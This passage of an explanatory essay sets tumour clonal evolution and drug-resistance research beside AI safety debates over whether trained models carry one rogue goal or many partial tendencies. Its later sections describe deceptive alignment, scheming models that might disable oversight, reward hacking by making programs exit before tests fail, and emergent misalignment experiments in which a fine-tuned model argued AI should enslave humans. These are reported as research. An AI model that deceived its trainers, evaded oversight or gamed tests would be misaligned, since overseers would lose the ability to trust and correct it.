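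Gruber, Bozic and colleagues (2019), in *Growth dynamics in naturally progressing chronic lymphocytic leukaemia*, analyzed growth in 107 patients. Some leukemias grew exponentially, while others grew logistically, slowing until the cell count leveled off. According to *Clonal Evolution of High-Risk Chronic Lymphocytic Leukemia*, patients with exponential growth tended to have more driver mutations and larger shifts between subclones, and they needed treatment sooner. In logistic growth, the subclones' proportions were more often stable. Neutral evolution predicts stable proportions, but they can also occur among unequal subclones when all have nearly stopped growing, as in the model by Bozic and her co-authors described earlier.

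Many leukemias do not clearly fit either the logistic or the exponential growth pattern. *Pre-diagnostic trajectories of lymphocytosis predict time to treatment and death* applied the same classification to a later group of patients and found 246 with logistic growth, 25 with exponential growth and 277 whose pattern was indeterminate. Driver mutations also do not reliably indicate rapid growth. *CLL cells cumulate genetic aberrations prior to the first therapy* followed 35 untreated patients and found that mutations kept accumulating even in inactive disease. Some patients had mutations in the driver genes *NOTCH1* or *SF3B1* but showed no sign of active disease during long follow-up.

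### What changes between treatment and relapse

In 2013 Dan Landau, Catherine Wu and colleagues published a study of 149 patients with chronic lymphocytic leukemia, 18 of whom they had sampled twice. The proportions of subclones changed substantially in ten of the 12 patients who received chemotherapy between samples, but in only one of the six who did not. This is weak evidence that chemotherapy caused the shifts, because doctors tend to treat patients whose disease is already more active. The expanding subclones often had driver mutations in genes such as *SF3B1* and *TP53*. Patients with a subclonal driver mutation at the start also progressed faster.

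The team's 2015 study compared samples from 59 patients before treatment and at relapse and found large clonal shifts in 57 of them. In 18 patients, the clone that dominated at relapse was already detectable before treatment. Targeted drugs can also cause such shifts. *The evolutionary landscape of chronic lymphocytic leukemia treated with ibrutinib targeted therapy* estimated growth and death rates for individual subclones in four patients on ibrutinib.

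Li Ding, Timothy Ley and colleagues (2012) sequenced the whole genomes of leukemia cells from eight patients with acute myeloid leukemia, a fast-growing blood cancer, at diagnosis and relapse. The relapses came from clones that had survived chemotherapy and gained new mutations. In some patients this was the main clone, and in others it was a minor subclone, which in one case had made up only about 5% of the leukemia at diagnosis. The relapse samples also had more mutations of a type that chemotherapy could have caused by damaging DNA, which fits Nowell's warning that treatment might speed up a tumor's evolution.

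A minor subclone can take over by luck after chemotherapy. If treatment leaves only ten of a billion cells alive, genetic drift is strong again, and a rare subclone may happen to include several of the survivors. Selection is a better explanation when mutations in the same gene become more common in one patient after another, as *TP53* mutations do in treated CLL.

### Tumor DNA in the blood

Repeated biopsies of a solid tumor are risky, and two biopsies from different places can differ even if the tumor has not changed. Blood tests partly solve these problems. Dying cancer cells release fragments of DNA, called circulating tumor DNA, into the blood, so one sample can contain mutations from several metastases.

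In *Multifocal clonal evolution characterized using circulating tumour DNA*, Murtaza, Dawson and colleagues (2015) compared blood and tumor samples from one woman with metastatic breast cancer over about three years. Truncal mutations were the most common in her blood, followed by mutations shared by some metastases and then by private mutations, which were found in only one. When metastases responded differently to treatment, the levels of their private mutations in her blood changed accordingly.

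Early cancers release much less DNA. In 2017 Christopher Abbosh, Charles Swanton and colleagues designed a separate blood test for each of 96 patients in the TRACERx lung study, using mutations from the patient's own tumor. They detected tumor DNA before surgery in 46 patients. After surgery they followed 24 patients, 14 of whom relapsed. The tests detected tumor DNA before or at relapse in 13 of the 14, typically 70 days before a scan confirmed it.

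The team estimated that a tumor of 10 cubic centimeters produces a variant allele frequency of about 0.1% in the blood. In a sample with 10,000 copies of the genome, a truncal mutation would then appear in about ten copies, and a mutation in a tenth of the cancer cells would appear in about one. Researchers can improve the odds of detecting a subclone by combining all the mutations that mark it. With 30 such mutations, they should find about 30 mutant fragments.

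Abbosh and colleagues used this approach in 2023 on 1,069 blood samples from 197 patients, typically tracking 200 mutations per patient. In blood taken before surgery, the subclones that later founded metastases were larger, on average, than those that did not. This is stronger evidence than a family tree drawn after relapse, because the researchers measured the subclones before the metastases appeared. But a larger subclone has more cells that could spread, so its cells may not have been individually better at spreading.

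A subclone's share of the DNA in the blood can differ from its share of the cancer. In the 2017 study, the test detected nearly all squamous lung tumors but only about a fifth of adenocarcinomas, so some tumors release more DNA than others. A subclone that is dying quickly may also release more DNA for a time and appear to be growing.

Blood tests can still give early warning of resistance. *Multidimensional tumor heterogeneity and its role in therapeutic resistance* (Mubin, Alnukhali and colleagues, 2026) notes that colorectal cancer patients given antibodies against the receptor EGFR can have *RAS* mutations in their blood months before a scan shows progression. *Actionable genetic landscape and dynamics in circulating DNA from 12,827 patients* reports that many patients with metastatic breast cancer have several different mutations in the same resistance gene. This suggests parallel evolution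 under treatment, although a blood test, like bulk sequencing, usually can't show which mutations share a cell.

Doctors can also act on these warnings. *Eco-Evolutionary Thinking in Metastatic Breast Cancer* cites two trials, PADA-1 and SERENA-6, that tested switching drugs when mutations in the estrogen receptor gene *ESR1* appeared in patients' blood. In PADA-1, the median time before the cancer progressed was 11.9 months for patients randomly assigned to switch, compared with 5.7 months for those who stayed on their original drug.

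### Resistance before the first dose

A drug can select resistant cells that already exist, or cells can become resistant during treatment. In 1943 Salvador Luria and Max Delbrück devised a way to tell these possibilities apart in bacteria. They grew many separate cultures and exposed each to a virus that kills bacteria. If the virus had caused the resistance, all the cultures should have had similar numbers of resistant cells. Instead, most had few and some had very many, as expected if mutations arose at random before exposure and the cells that mutated earliest had more time to multiply.

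As an earlier example showed, a tumor is likely to gain resistance mutations before treatment. If u is the chance that a cell division produces one, and the tumor grows to N cells without any cell death, which takes about N divisions, the expected number is

u × N

In the earlier example, u was one in 100 million, which gives about ten mutations in a tumor of a billion cells. This rate is plausible if a change to any of ten DNA letters makes a cell resistant, because each letter mutates roughly once in a billion divisions.

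Cell death does not change this estimate much. At the rates used earlier for a moderately aggressive cancer, a tumor goes through 14 divisions for every cell it adds, so it gains about 140 resistance mutations. But only 7% of new lineages survive, so about ten remain, as before. The chance that a tumor has no surviving resistant lineage is e^(−uN), or about 90% at ten million cells, 37% at 100 million and 0.005% at a billion.

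These estimates assume that the mutation is harmless before treatment. If it slows growth, the resistant lineages will be smaller and fewer will survive. Even if the mutation is harmless, in a tumor without cell death the ten lineages would typically contain only a few dozen cells altogether, far too few for ordinary sequencing to detect.

The calculation also supports combining drugs. If resistance to each of two drugs requires a separate mutation that occurs at the same rate, and no cells die, only a few of every million tumors with a billion cells should contain a cell with both mutations. In 2013, Ivana Bozic, Martin Nowak and colleagues concluded from a more detailed model that two drugs given together could control many cancers for a long time. The advantage mostly disappears if a single mutation protects against both drugs.

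Patient data fit the idea that resistance arises before treatment. In 2012 Luis Diaz, Bert Vogelstein and colleagues reported that *KRAS* mutations appeared in the blood of nine of 24 colorectal cancer patients treated with an antibody against EGFR, generally after five to six months. A lineage that began as one cell at the start of treatment would have to double every five days to reach a billion cells in five months. Tumors usually take at least 60 days to double, so the mutant cells had probably been multiplying before treatment began.

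*Pre-Adaptive States and Evolutionary Trajectories in Breast Cancer Drug Resistance* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes more direct evidence from a single-cell study of eight patients with triple-negative breast cancer. In some patients whose cancer survived chemotherapy, a minority of the cells sampled before treatment already had the copy-number profile that dominated afterward. The review also cites the PALOMA-3 trial, in which many patients had *ESR1* mutations before starting the trial drugs. This is weaker evidence of spontaneous resistance, because the patients had already received hormone therapy, which selects for such mutations.

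Resistance can begin without a mutation. Choi and colleagues describe cells that survive the first doses through a reversible change of state and may acquire a resistance mutation later. The reversibility could explain why some patients respond to the same drug again after a break in treatment.

### Competitive release

Before treatment, sensitive cells may slow the growth of resistant ones by taking up space, oxygen and nutrients. A drug that kills the sensitive cells removes this competition and lets the resistant cells grow faster, an effect called competitive release.

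In a simple model, a tumor's surroundings can support at most K cells, and growth slows as the tumor approaches this limit. If S is the number of sensitive cells, R the number of resistant cells and r their maximum growth rate, the resistant cells grow at a rate of

r × [1 − (S + R)/K]

When the tumor is at 95% of its size limit and resistant cells are very rare, the resistant cells grow at 5% of their maximum rate. If a drug then kills nine-tenths of the sensitive cells, the tumor shrinks to about 10% of its limit, and the resistant cells grow at about 90% of their maximum rate, 18 times as fast as before.

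A resistant relapse does not by itself show that competitive release occurred. Killing the sensitive cells would increase the resistant cells' share of the tumor even if the resistant cells grew no faster than before. To identify competitive release, researchers need to measure the resistant cells' growth rate before and during treatment, which is difficult when these cells are too rare to detect beforehand.

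Sud and Houlston warn that selection during treatment is not evidence of selection before it. For example, a lung cancer cell with the *EGFR* mutation T790M can survive drugs that kill neighboring cells. Before treatment, the mutation is often rare or undetectable and may be neutral or even harmful, but it can spread rapidly once treatment starts. A tumor could therefore evolve neutrally for years and then undergo a selective sweep within months.

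### Adaptive therapy as a test

Doctors usually give as much of a cancer drug as the patient can tolerate. In 2009 Robert Gatenby and colleagues proposed adaptive therapy, which aims to keep enough drug-sensitive cells alive to suppress the resistant ones. The doctor reduces or stops the drug once the tumor has shrunk somewhat and resumes treatment when it grows back. In their experiments on mice with human ovarian tumors, adjusting the dose this way controlled the tumors for longer than standard high doses.

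The strategy depends on competition between sensitive and resistant cells. If resistant cells grow at the same rate whether or not sensitive cells are present, stopping the drug only lets the sensitive cells grow back. It helps if resistance makes cells less fit without the drug, because the sensitive cells then outgrow the resistant ones during breaks. But the laboratory games described earlier suggest that these conditions may not always hold. In one, normal connective-tissue cells were enough to give resistant cancer cells an advantage without the drug.

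Jingsong Zhang, Gatenby and colleagues tested adaptive therapy in men with metastatic prostate cancer who were taking abiraterone, a drug that blocks testosterone production. They tracked the cancer by measuring PSA, a protein that prostate cells release into the blood. Each patient stopped the drug when his PSA had fallen to half its starting level and resumed it when his PSA returned to its starting level. In 2017 the team reported that the cancer had progressed in one of 11 patients. The median time to progression was at least 27 months, compared with about 16.5 months in published results for standard treatment, and patients used about half as much of the drug.

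The comparison with published results was unfair because the trial accepted only men whose PSA had dropped substantially on abiraterone, while the published figure included men who had not responded. Hitesh Mistry also criticized the trial's analysis and reporting in 2021. The team's 2022 report used a better comparison group of 16 men who had responded to the drug and met the trial's requirements but chose standard treatment.

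| Outcome reported in 2022 | Adaptive therapy (17 men) | Standard treatment (16 men) |
|---|---|---|
| Median time to progression | 33.5 months | 14.3 months |
| Median survival | 58.5 months | 31.3 months |

Four of the men on adaptive therapy were still stable after 53 to 70 months. The differences are large, but the men were not assigned to their groups at random. Those who chose adaptive therapy may have been healthier or had slower-growing cancers, and with so few patients, a few unusual cases could shift the medians substantially. PSA indicates roughly how much cancer there is, not what share of it is resistant, so the trial did not directly show that sensitive cells had held back resistant ones.

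Larger randomized trials show that treatment breaks alone do not reliably delay resistance. Maha Hussain and colleagues reported in 2013 that among 1,535 men with metastatic prostate cancer, median survival was 5.1 years with intermittent hormone therapy and 5.8 years with continuous therapy, a difference that could have been due to chance. Alain Algazi and colleagues reported in 2020 that among 206 patients with melanoma, the cancer progressed after a median of 5.5 months with scheduled breaks and 9 months without them. Neither trial tested adaptive therapy. The men in the first trial took hormone therapy for seven months before any break, which probably killed most of their sensitive cells, and the melanoma patients' breaks followed a fixed schedule regardless of changes in the tumor.

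A fair test must randomly assign patients to adaptive or standard dosing of the same drug. Two trials have this design. ANZadapt uses hormone-blocking drugs in prostate cancer, and ACTOv uses carboplatin in ovarian cancer. In July 2026, Sud and Houlston wrote that such strategies were appealing in theory but still hard to put into practice, and they called for prospective studies of whether evolutionary measurements improve care.

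### Branched breast cancers that progressed more slowly

Lv, Lan and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration of the clonal evolution and construction of the tumor clonal evolution*, reported that patients with branched metastatic breast cancers did better than those with linear ones. One would expect the opposite if variety gives selection more to act on. They sequenced 1,021 genes from tumor DNA in the blood of 139 patients at two or more times, before and after the cancer progressed on treatment. They used the mutation frequencies to reconstruct family trees for the cancers of 129 patients, and classified 89 as branched and 40 as linear.

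The researchers had data on the next treatment for 86 of these patients. The cancer progressed after a median of 4.0 months in those with branched trees and 2.2 months in those with linear ones. At any given time, the risk of progression or death was about half as high in the branched group. Linear trees were more common in triple-negative cancers, which tend to progress faster, but the difference remained after the team accounted for breast cancer subtype.

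The result did not extend to survival. In the original patients, the shape of the tree was not significantly related to survival after adjustment for other factors, and the team found no association in 267 patients from other hospitals (P = 0.97). They did not report whether the difference in time to progression appeared in this second group, so that finding rests on the original 86 patients. The article is also inconsistent, linking branched evolution to better treatment results in its abstract but to poor outcomes in its closing section.

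Lv and colleagues also measured how quickly heterogeneity increased between two blood samples. They divided the highest variant allele frequency in each sample by the average frequency, a ratio that rises as rarer mutations appear, and calculated its change per day. Patients whose heterogeneity increased more slowly survived longer in both groups, even though a branched tree was associated with slower progression in the same study.

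Other studies have mostly linked heterogeneity to worse outcomes. Subclonal drivers predicted faster progression in Landau's CLL patients, and large recent subclones predicted relapse in the TRACERx lung study. Noemi Andor and colleagues (2016) analyzed 1,165 tumors of 12 types and found a higher risk of death when a sample contained more than two clones. But the risk was lower when copy-number changes affected either very little or most of the genome.

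In *Exploring potential molecular resistance and clonal evolution in advanced HER2-positive gastric cancer*, patients whose trees had several branching points progressed after a median of 3.23 months, compared with 8.62 months for the rest. Only five patients had such trees, and the comparison group included six patients with linear trees and 11 with a single branching point, whom Lv and colleagues would have classified as branched.

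These studies measured different things, so their results need not conflict. A tree based on blood DNA also depends on which mutations the test can detect. In heavily treated patients like those in the breast cancer study, a tree may look linear because a resistant clone has already displaced the other clones. If that clone also resisted the next drug, the cancer would progress quickly, even if the cancer had been highly branched before treatment.

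## One rogue optimizer or many partial deviations: the arguments about trained AI models

AI safety researchers have a dispute similar to the one about tumors. Training can leave an AI model with tendencies its developers did not intend, and these might all serve one goal or be separate habits that appear in different situations. Filan (2023), introducing an interview with the shard theory researcher Quintin Pope, asks whether superhuman AI will look like "ruthless coherent utility optimization" or "a mishmash of contextually activated desires".

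### How gradient descent shapes a model

A neural network is a program whose behavior depends on adjustable numbers called weights. A large network has billions of them. Developers choose a loss function, which measures how far the network's outputs are from the ones they want, and reduce the loss by gradient descent. A computer calculates whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower the loss, then shifts each weight slightly in whichever direction lowers the loss. It repeats this step many times with different examples.

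Suppose a network has a single weight, w, and multiplies its input by w. The input is 2, the correct output is 6, and w starts at 1, so the output is 2 and the squared error is 16. The slope of the squared error with respect to w is −16, so with a step size of 0.05, w rises by 0.8 to 1.8. The output is now 3.6 and the squared error is 5.76. Further steps bring w close to 3. In reinforcement learning, developers score the network's actions instead, and training makes high-scoring actions more likely.

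Developers choose the loss, but not how the network reduces it. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues consider what would follow if the network's method were itself a search. They define an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective it represents internally. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but is not an optimizer, because it doesn't search. A learned optimizer, or mesa-optimizer, is a trained network that does search this way.

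Inner misalignment occurs when a trained model pursues something other than what its training rewarded or its developers intended. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a network trained to find the door in a maze. If every door in training is red, a network that seeks doors and one that seeks red objects earn the same reward. The two would behave differently only in a maze with blue doors and other red objects.

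### A planner and a bundle of reflexes

Astral Codex Ten's *Deceptively Aligned Mesa-Optimizers* (2022) describes a robot trained to put strawberries in a metal bucket. Because it is trained only on sunny days, it learns to throw strawberries at the brightest thing nearby, which is the gleaming bucket. Its developers later test it at night beside a streetlight. If the robot is a bundle of reflexes, it throws the strawberries at the streetlight, and the developers can correct it. If it is a planner that understands the test, it may throw them in the bucket for now so that the developers don't change its goal.

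Both robots are misaligned, but the planner's goal determines what it does in every situation, including when it hides that goal. The other robot could have several unrelated faults, such as also grabbing at people's red noses, and correcting one might not correct the others.

### The case for a single goal

Hubinger and colleagues argue that varied tasks favor learned optimizers. They measure optimization power in bits, where each bit halves the number of options that remain. Training has a total of P bits to spend. It can spend f(x) of them on building a search process that contributes x bits whenever the network runs, and divide the rest among N situations that each need different behavior. The total applied to each situation is then

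(P − f(x))/N + x

For example, let P be 1,000 and suppose that a 20-bit search process takes 400 bits to build. With ten situations, fixed rules alone provide 100 bits per situation, while a network with search has 60 bits from rules and 20 from search, or 80 in total. With 100 situations, fixed rules alone provide 10 bits per situation, while the network with search has 6 + 20, or 26. Search becomes worthwhile above 20 situations. Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model with questionable assumptions, including that the number of bits needed to build a search process does not depend on how varied the situations are.

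Hubinger and colleagues also explain how a wrong goal could survive training. In one example, an agent plays five rounds on a small grid. Training rewards it for reaching corner A, but its goal is to reach corner B as often as possible. The developers can modify it only after each of the first two rounds. If it goes to B at once, the developers change its goal, and it reaches B only once. If it goes to A twice and then to B, it reaches B three times. Hubinger and colleagues call this behavior deceptive alignment. It requires a goal that extends beyond the next modification, some knowledge of what training rewards, and an expectation that the threat of modification will end.

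The argument that trained models perform search does not by itself show that they have a single goal. Hubinger and colleagues say they assume that search provides enough structure to expect coherent objectives, and that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for such objectives.

In *Scheming AIs* (2023), Joe Carlsmith gives a reason why one goal might displace others. He imagines a model trained to collect gold coins that ends up with two motives, getting reward and getting gold things. If a gold cupcake appears, the model gets less reward by going after it, so training will tend to weaken the motive to get gold things. Strong pressure for reward might therefore produce models with purer motives over time. But the pressure acts only where the motives lead to different behavior in training, and Carlsmith still considers mixed motives fairly plausible.

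### Coherence arguments and their critics

Another argument for a single goal comes from decision theory. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay a dollar for each trade it prefers. Starting with A, it pays to get C, then B, then A again, and ends up where it started but three dollars poorer. Theorems by John von Neumann, Oskar Morgenstern and others show that an agent whose preferences satisfy certain consistency rules acts as if it maximizes expected utility, the average value of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. Eliezer Yudkowsky and others have argued that capable AI systems should come to act this way too, because inconsistency wastes resources.

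Rohin Shah objected in 2018 that the theorems do not imply goals in the ordinary sense. Any behavior maximizes some utility function if the function can assign value to whole histories of actions. For example, a robot that only twitches maximizes a utility function that values twitching. Hubinger and colleagues similarly point out that a bottle cap perfectly fulfills the objective of behaving like a bottle cap.

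Elliott Thornley argued in 2023 that an agent can also avoid such losses without being able to rank every pair of options. Suppose it can't rank job A against job B, or B against a third job that is slightly worse than A. It might swap A for B and then B for the worse job. It can prevent this by never accepting something worse than an option it has already turned down.

Coherence arguments are therefore strongest for inconsistencies that reduce a model's reward during training. A model might flatter users in conversation but be blunt in code reviews. If both habits earn reward, training does not push the model to treat honesty the same way in both settings. One of Carlsmith's top candidates for how thinking about alignment might be substantially misguided is that it relies too heavily on picturing AI systems as expected utility maximizers.

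### The case for many tendencies

Shard theory, which Alex Turner and Quintin Pope set out in 2022, starts from how reward changes a learner. *Shard theory is it true for humans* describes their example of a baby who enjoys juice and gradually learns to grab the pouch, then to look for it. Each reward strengthens whatever produced the successful action in that situation. The result should be a collection of "shards", influences on behavior that are active in particular contexts, rather than one goal that applies everywhere. In an essay included in *Shard Theory* (Pope, Turner and colleagues, 2022), Turner argues that reward shapes a system's values without necessarily becoming what the system values.

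Shard theory is plausible for habits that form through repeated rewards, but it leaves open how far those habits later combine. *Shard theory is it true for humans* objects that the theory does not address top-down influences, which may make human value learning less local. For example, someone who learns that a brand of juice is contaminated may immediately avoid it everywhere, without drinking it again. The theory is also hard to refute because it does not specify how to identify or count shards in a network.

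Carlsmith distinguishes "clean" from "messy" goal-directedness. A cleanly goal-directed model has something like a slot for its goal and separate abilities for achieving whatever goal is in the slot, so training could change the goal and immediately redirect all the abilities. In a messy model, goals, beliefs, skills and habits are tangled together. He thinks people are somewhere in between, since they can plan for unfamiliar tasks but also reach for a cookie without having decided to. Rules of thumb can outperform explicit planning in familiar surroundings. A bond trader with good instincts may beat one who reasons through every trade, although the same instincts could fail when trading cryptocurrencies.

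Messy goals could make deception harder to sustain. Carlsmith imagines two workers on a factory farm, one who loves the work and one who secretly supports animal rights and is there to earn money to donate. The second will probably do the job less well because compassion interferes with the tasks. If a model's values and skills are similarly entangled, a model that only pretends to share its developers' aims may perform worse, and training would then select against it. Carlsmith adds that agents with messy goals can still seek power, as people do.

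Sohl-Dickstein (2023) argues that greater intelligence may bring less coherence. He asked scientists he knew to list 60 animals, people, organizations and machine learning models. Five people ranked the entries by intelligence and six by coherence, without knowing his hypothesis. Among living creatures, organizations and models, the raters judged the more intelligent entries less coherent. Sohl-Dickstein concludes that misaligned AI is more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to pursue a wrong goal relentlessly, and that its faults should be visible throughout development.

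The survey is weak evidence for this. Its raters agreed about intelligence but differed widely about coherence, and Sohl-Dickstein acknowledges that people may judge a clever agent incoherent because they do not understand its plans. Researchers at Anthropic have since tested the idea with measurements on AI models.

A less coherent system can also be more effective. Sohl-Dickstein suggests calculating a system's effective capability by multiplying its total capability by the share it applies coherently. A system with a capability of 10 and a coherent share of 80% has an effective capability of 8, while one with a capability of 100 and a share of 30% has 30. Jakub therefore argues in *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment* that asking how much influence a system exerts is more useful than asking how coherent it is.

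### Different motives with the same behavior

In 2025 Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris proposed the behavioral selection model, which does not assume either a single rogue optimizer or many partial deviations. It treats a trained model as containing cognitive patterns, which are computations that influence the model's behavior. A pattern gains influence if the actions it produces during training lead to its being reinforced. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a follow-up post, describes several kinds of pattern that could gain influence this way. Fitness-seekers aim for reward, or for influence in deployment, as an end in itself. Schemers aim for long-term power and behave well in training to get it. Kludges are collections of narrower aims that happened to earn reward, such as flattering users or writing code that passes only the known tests.

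If each pattern of motives produces the behavior that training rewards most, training does not select between them. In deployment, however, a schemer might disable oversight, while a kludge would be unlikely to pursue such an unfamiliar strategy competently. Cheating on tests is therefore not enough to show which kind of motive a model has.

The same difficulty arises in tumors with resistance mutations such as T790M, which may make no difference until treatment begins. The follow-up post uses human motives, such as status and curiosity, as its examples, so the comparison with drug resistance is an extrapolation. The comparison is also limited because a scheming model would behave well in expectation of a change in its circumstances, while a resistance mutation does not let a cell anticipate treatment.

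The post also notes that the model leaves out the possibility of an AI system revising its motives by reflecting on them, which could matter more than training. Sohl-Dickstein, too, says that sufficiently intelligent systems might use their intelligence to become more coherent. An AI system could therefore begin with many partial tendencies and end with something closer to a single goal.

### What could count as a population

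A tumor evolves because its cells vary, pass on their differences, and leave unequal numbers of descendants. In AI, the parts of a network, separate training runs, and running copies of a model each meet some of these conditions.

| Possible population | Variation | Heredity | Selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuits within one network | Yes | Weights persist between training steps, but circuits do not reproduce | Training strengthens or weakens circuits through their effect on the loss |
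| Training runs | Yes, in starting weights, data and settings | Only if a later run reuses an earlier one's weights or settings | Developers keep the runs that perform best |
| Running copies of a model | Mostly in their instructions and stored notes | Copies have the same weights, and some can pass on notes | Developers and users run more copies of the models they prefer |

Circuits, the groups of connected weights that perform particular computations, are the closest match to the idea of many tendencies inside one model. But they leave no offspring, and one circuit does not grow by taking another's place. Suppose one circuit responds to red objects and another to doors, both start at zero, and their outputs for a red door must add up to 1. Gradient descent changes the red circuit nine times as fast. Both stop changing when the error reaches zero, with the red circuit at 0.9 and the door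 circuit at 0.1. The faster circuit has limited the slower one, somewhat as clonal interference does, but has not displaced it. The network then responds to a blue door at only a tenth of the intended strength.

Hubinger and colleagues point out that gradient descent adjusts each weight given the current values of the others, so the benefit of a new process depends on which processes already exist. A mutation's effect on fitness similarly depends on the cell's other mutations. This makes a network under training more like a single lineage whose genome keeps changing than a tumor with many subclones. However, mutations arise whether or not they help, while each gradient step is calculated to reduce the training loss. Still, under simplifying assumptions, including very small mutations, the average effect of natural selection can match a gradient step.

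Training runs can form a true evolving population. In population-based training, which DeepMind researchers introduced in 2017, many networks train side by side. Weaker networks periodically copy the weights of stronger ones, with small changes to their training settings. However, selection acts on whole networks, and in a population of only a few dozen, chance has a large effect.

Running copies are far more numerous, but their weights are identical, so selection has little to act on. That could change if copies acquire lasting memories, keep learning or share what they have learned. The follow-up post on behavioral selection predicts that cultural processes of this kind will explain much of AI systems' motivation once the systems are stable enough to take part in them. Some researchers also worry that competition among companies and armed forces will favor AI systems that deceive and gain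 power. That worry is about selection among deployed systems rather than among the parts of one network.

### Sweeps, branches, drift and bursts in a model

The patterns of tumor evolution can still suggest what to look for in a model, as long as readers don't take the terms to mean that parts of the model reproduce. The equivalent of a selective sweep would be one goal taking over behavior that separate habits used to control, as in Carlsmith's account of motives becoming purer. The model's mistakes in unrelated situations would then serve that goal. Examining the finished model might not show whether the goal displaced others or was there from early on, just as a completed sweep is hard to recognize in a tumor. But developers can save copies of the model throughout training and compare them.

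Branching occurs literally when developers copy a model and train the copies separately, such as one for programming and one for conversation. Each copy inherits the original's tendencies and develops its own. Within one network, branching can only mean that different situations encourage different tendencies, which then persist together. These tendencies can share weights, whereas each cell in a subclone has its own DNA, so correcting one tendency may change another.

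Neutral drift would affect differences that do not change the training score. In the maze with red doors, some training runs might produce networks that seek doors, and others might produce networks that seek red things. If one outcome were more common, that would not prove it earned more reward, because gradient descent tends to find simple solutions first. Hubinger and colleagues describe something close to drift in a fully deceptive model. Its hidden goal no longer affects its behavior in training, so the goal stays fixed "excepting random drift" and any built-in preference for simpler or faster computation.

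A sudden burst would be a large change in behavior after little training. It could reflect a broad change inside the network, or a slowly growing circuit could cross a threshold. If the network acts on a circuit only when its output exceeds 0.5, growth from 0.49 to 0.51 changes the behavior completely. Copies of the network saved during training would show the gradual growth, whereas a tumor's intermediate cells may have died out. The size of the change needed could also depend on Carlsmith's distinction between cleanly organized and messy models. A small adjustment could turn a clean model into a schemer by replacing its goal, but a messy model might need changes to many habits and skills.

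### Comparisons with cancer and selfish genes

Some writers on AI safety forums compare misalignment to cancer. In one comparison, a deceptive model would pass its tests while pursuing another goal, much as a cancer cell may keep displaying normal markers to the immune system while its internal workings change. Others describe cancer cells as parts of the body that have lost contact with the signals that coordinate the whole. These comparisons concern a tumor's relationship to its host and do not address whether the tumor's cells are alike, so they don't help settle whether a model has one goal or many tendencies.

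Comparisons with cancer also make deception look easier than it may be. Immune evasion requires no foresight, because the immune system kills the cells it recognizes and the rest multiply. Deceptive alignment, as Hubinger and colleagues define it, requires a model to represent what training rewards and to expect the threat of modification to end. An evasive cancer cell is closer to a behavior that persists in a model because the tests happen to miss it.

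Forum writers have also likened parts of a network to selfish genes. An animal normally passes each of its two versions of a gene to about half of its offspring. Some versions reach more than half, such as a group of linked genes in mice that disables sperm lacking it. By analogy, a circuit might persist because disturbing it would raise the loss, even if it worked against the rest of the network. Supporters cite EURISKO, a program from the early 1980s that developed its own rules of thumb. One rule gained a high score by listing itself as the discoverer of other rules. But EURISKO scored each rule separately, so its rules could compete for credit in a way that a network's weights do not.

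Pope rejects a more common comparison, between training and human evolution. Natural selection favored reproduction, yet people use contraception. Hubinger and colleagues use a similar mismatch to illustrate inner misalignment, but call it only "an evocative analogy". In *Evolution is a bad analogy for AGI*, an essay in the series by Pope and colleagues, Pope argues that evolution influenced human values only indirectly. It shaped the genome, which sets up the brain's learning process, and people acquire their values by learning during their lives. Gradient descent, by contrast, acts directly on the network that makes the decisions. Pope therefore thinks that the way people learn values is better evidence about AI than the way humans evolved.

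The evolutionary analogy may fit recent models that reason at length before answering somewhat better than earlier ones, because they do much of their problem-solving between weight updates. But developers can also train on that reasoning, while evolution has no direct access to what an animal learns.

A comparison with tumors avoids part of Pope's objection, since mutations can change a cell's behavior without a lifetime of learning in between, but the comparison has another weakness. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* points out that current models first learn from vast amounts of human writing, so they acquire concepts such as honesty and helpfulness early, and these concepts are therefore more likely to shape their motives. A cancer cell also starts with a working genome, but selection within a tumor does not favor functions that serve only the body, whereas developers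 can directly reward a model for being honest and helpful.

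## One rogue optimizer or many partial deviations: the experiments on AI models

If a model's faults have one cause, training that produces one fault should produce others, and repairing one should help repair the rest. If the faults are separate habits, researchers should be able to create or remove them one at a time. Since 2025 researchers have tested these predictions, mostly by training a model to have one fault and then looking for others. Finding a shared cause would not show that the faults serve a shared goal, because a single change in training could make a model worse in many ways without giving it a goal.

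### Bad behavior that spreads

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller set of examples. In February 2025, Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples whose answers contained security flaws without mentioning them. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, and sometimes argued that AI should enslave humans. The team called this spread from a narrow task "emergent misalignment".

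*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) restates the original finding that the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% of the time on 48 questions fixed in advance. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers on the eight. Even on those eight, which were chosen to bring the problem out, most of the fine-tuned model's answers were not misaligned.

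The most informative control used the same flawed code but presented it as material for a security course. The broad misalignment largely disappeared, so flawed code alone was not enough to cause it. In another experiment, Betley's team trained a model to write insecure code only when a certain tag appeared in the prompt. Its answers to other questions were misaligned almost only when the tag was present.

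The effect also occurs in other models. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four openly available models on subtly harmful medical, legal or security answers. They then asked each model eight questions, usually 30 times each. Between 17% and 35% of the answers were misaligned, compared with at most 0.42% when the training answers were good.

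How far the misalignment spreads depends on the question. In one example from *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026), a model's harmlessness scores ranged from 73 on some questions to 99 on others, where a higher score is safer. The model's internal response to a question before the harmful training predicted 20% to 50% of this variation. The team also found that training models on the most downvoted chemistry answers from an online forum caused more misalignment than training them on the most upvoted ones, but even the upvoted answers caused some. Part of the effect may therefore come from overwriting earlier safety training rather than from learning to do harm.

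### From cheating on tests to sabotage

In November 2025 Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied reward hacking, a fault that models can pick up without harmful examples like those Betley's team chose. A model that reward hacks earns reward by exploiting a flaw in a test instead of doing the task, for example by making a program exit before the test can fail. MacDiarmid's team gave a model documents describing such tricks, then trained it by reinforcement learning on coding tasks that Anthropic had used in real training.

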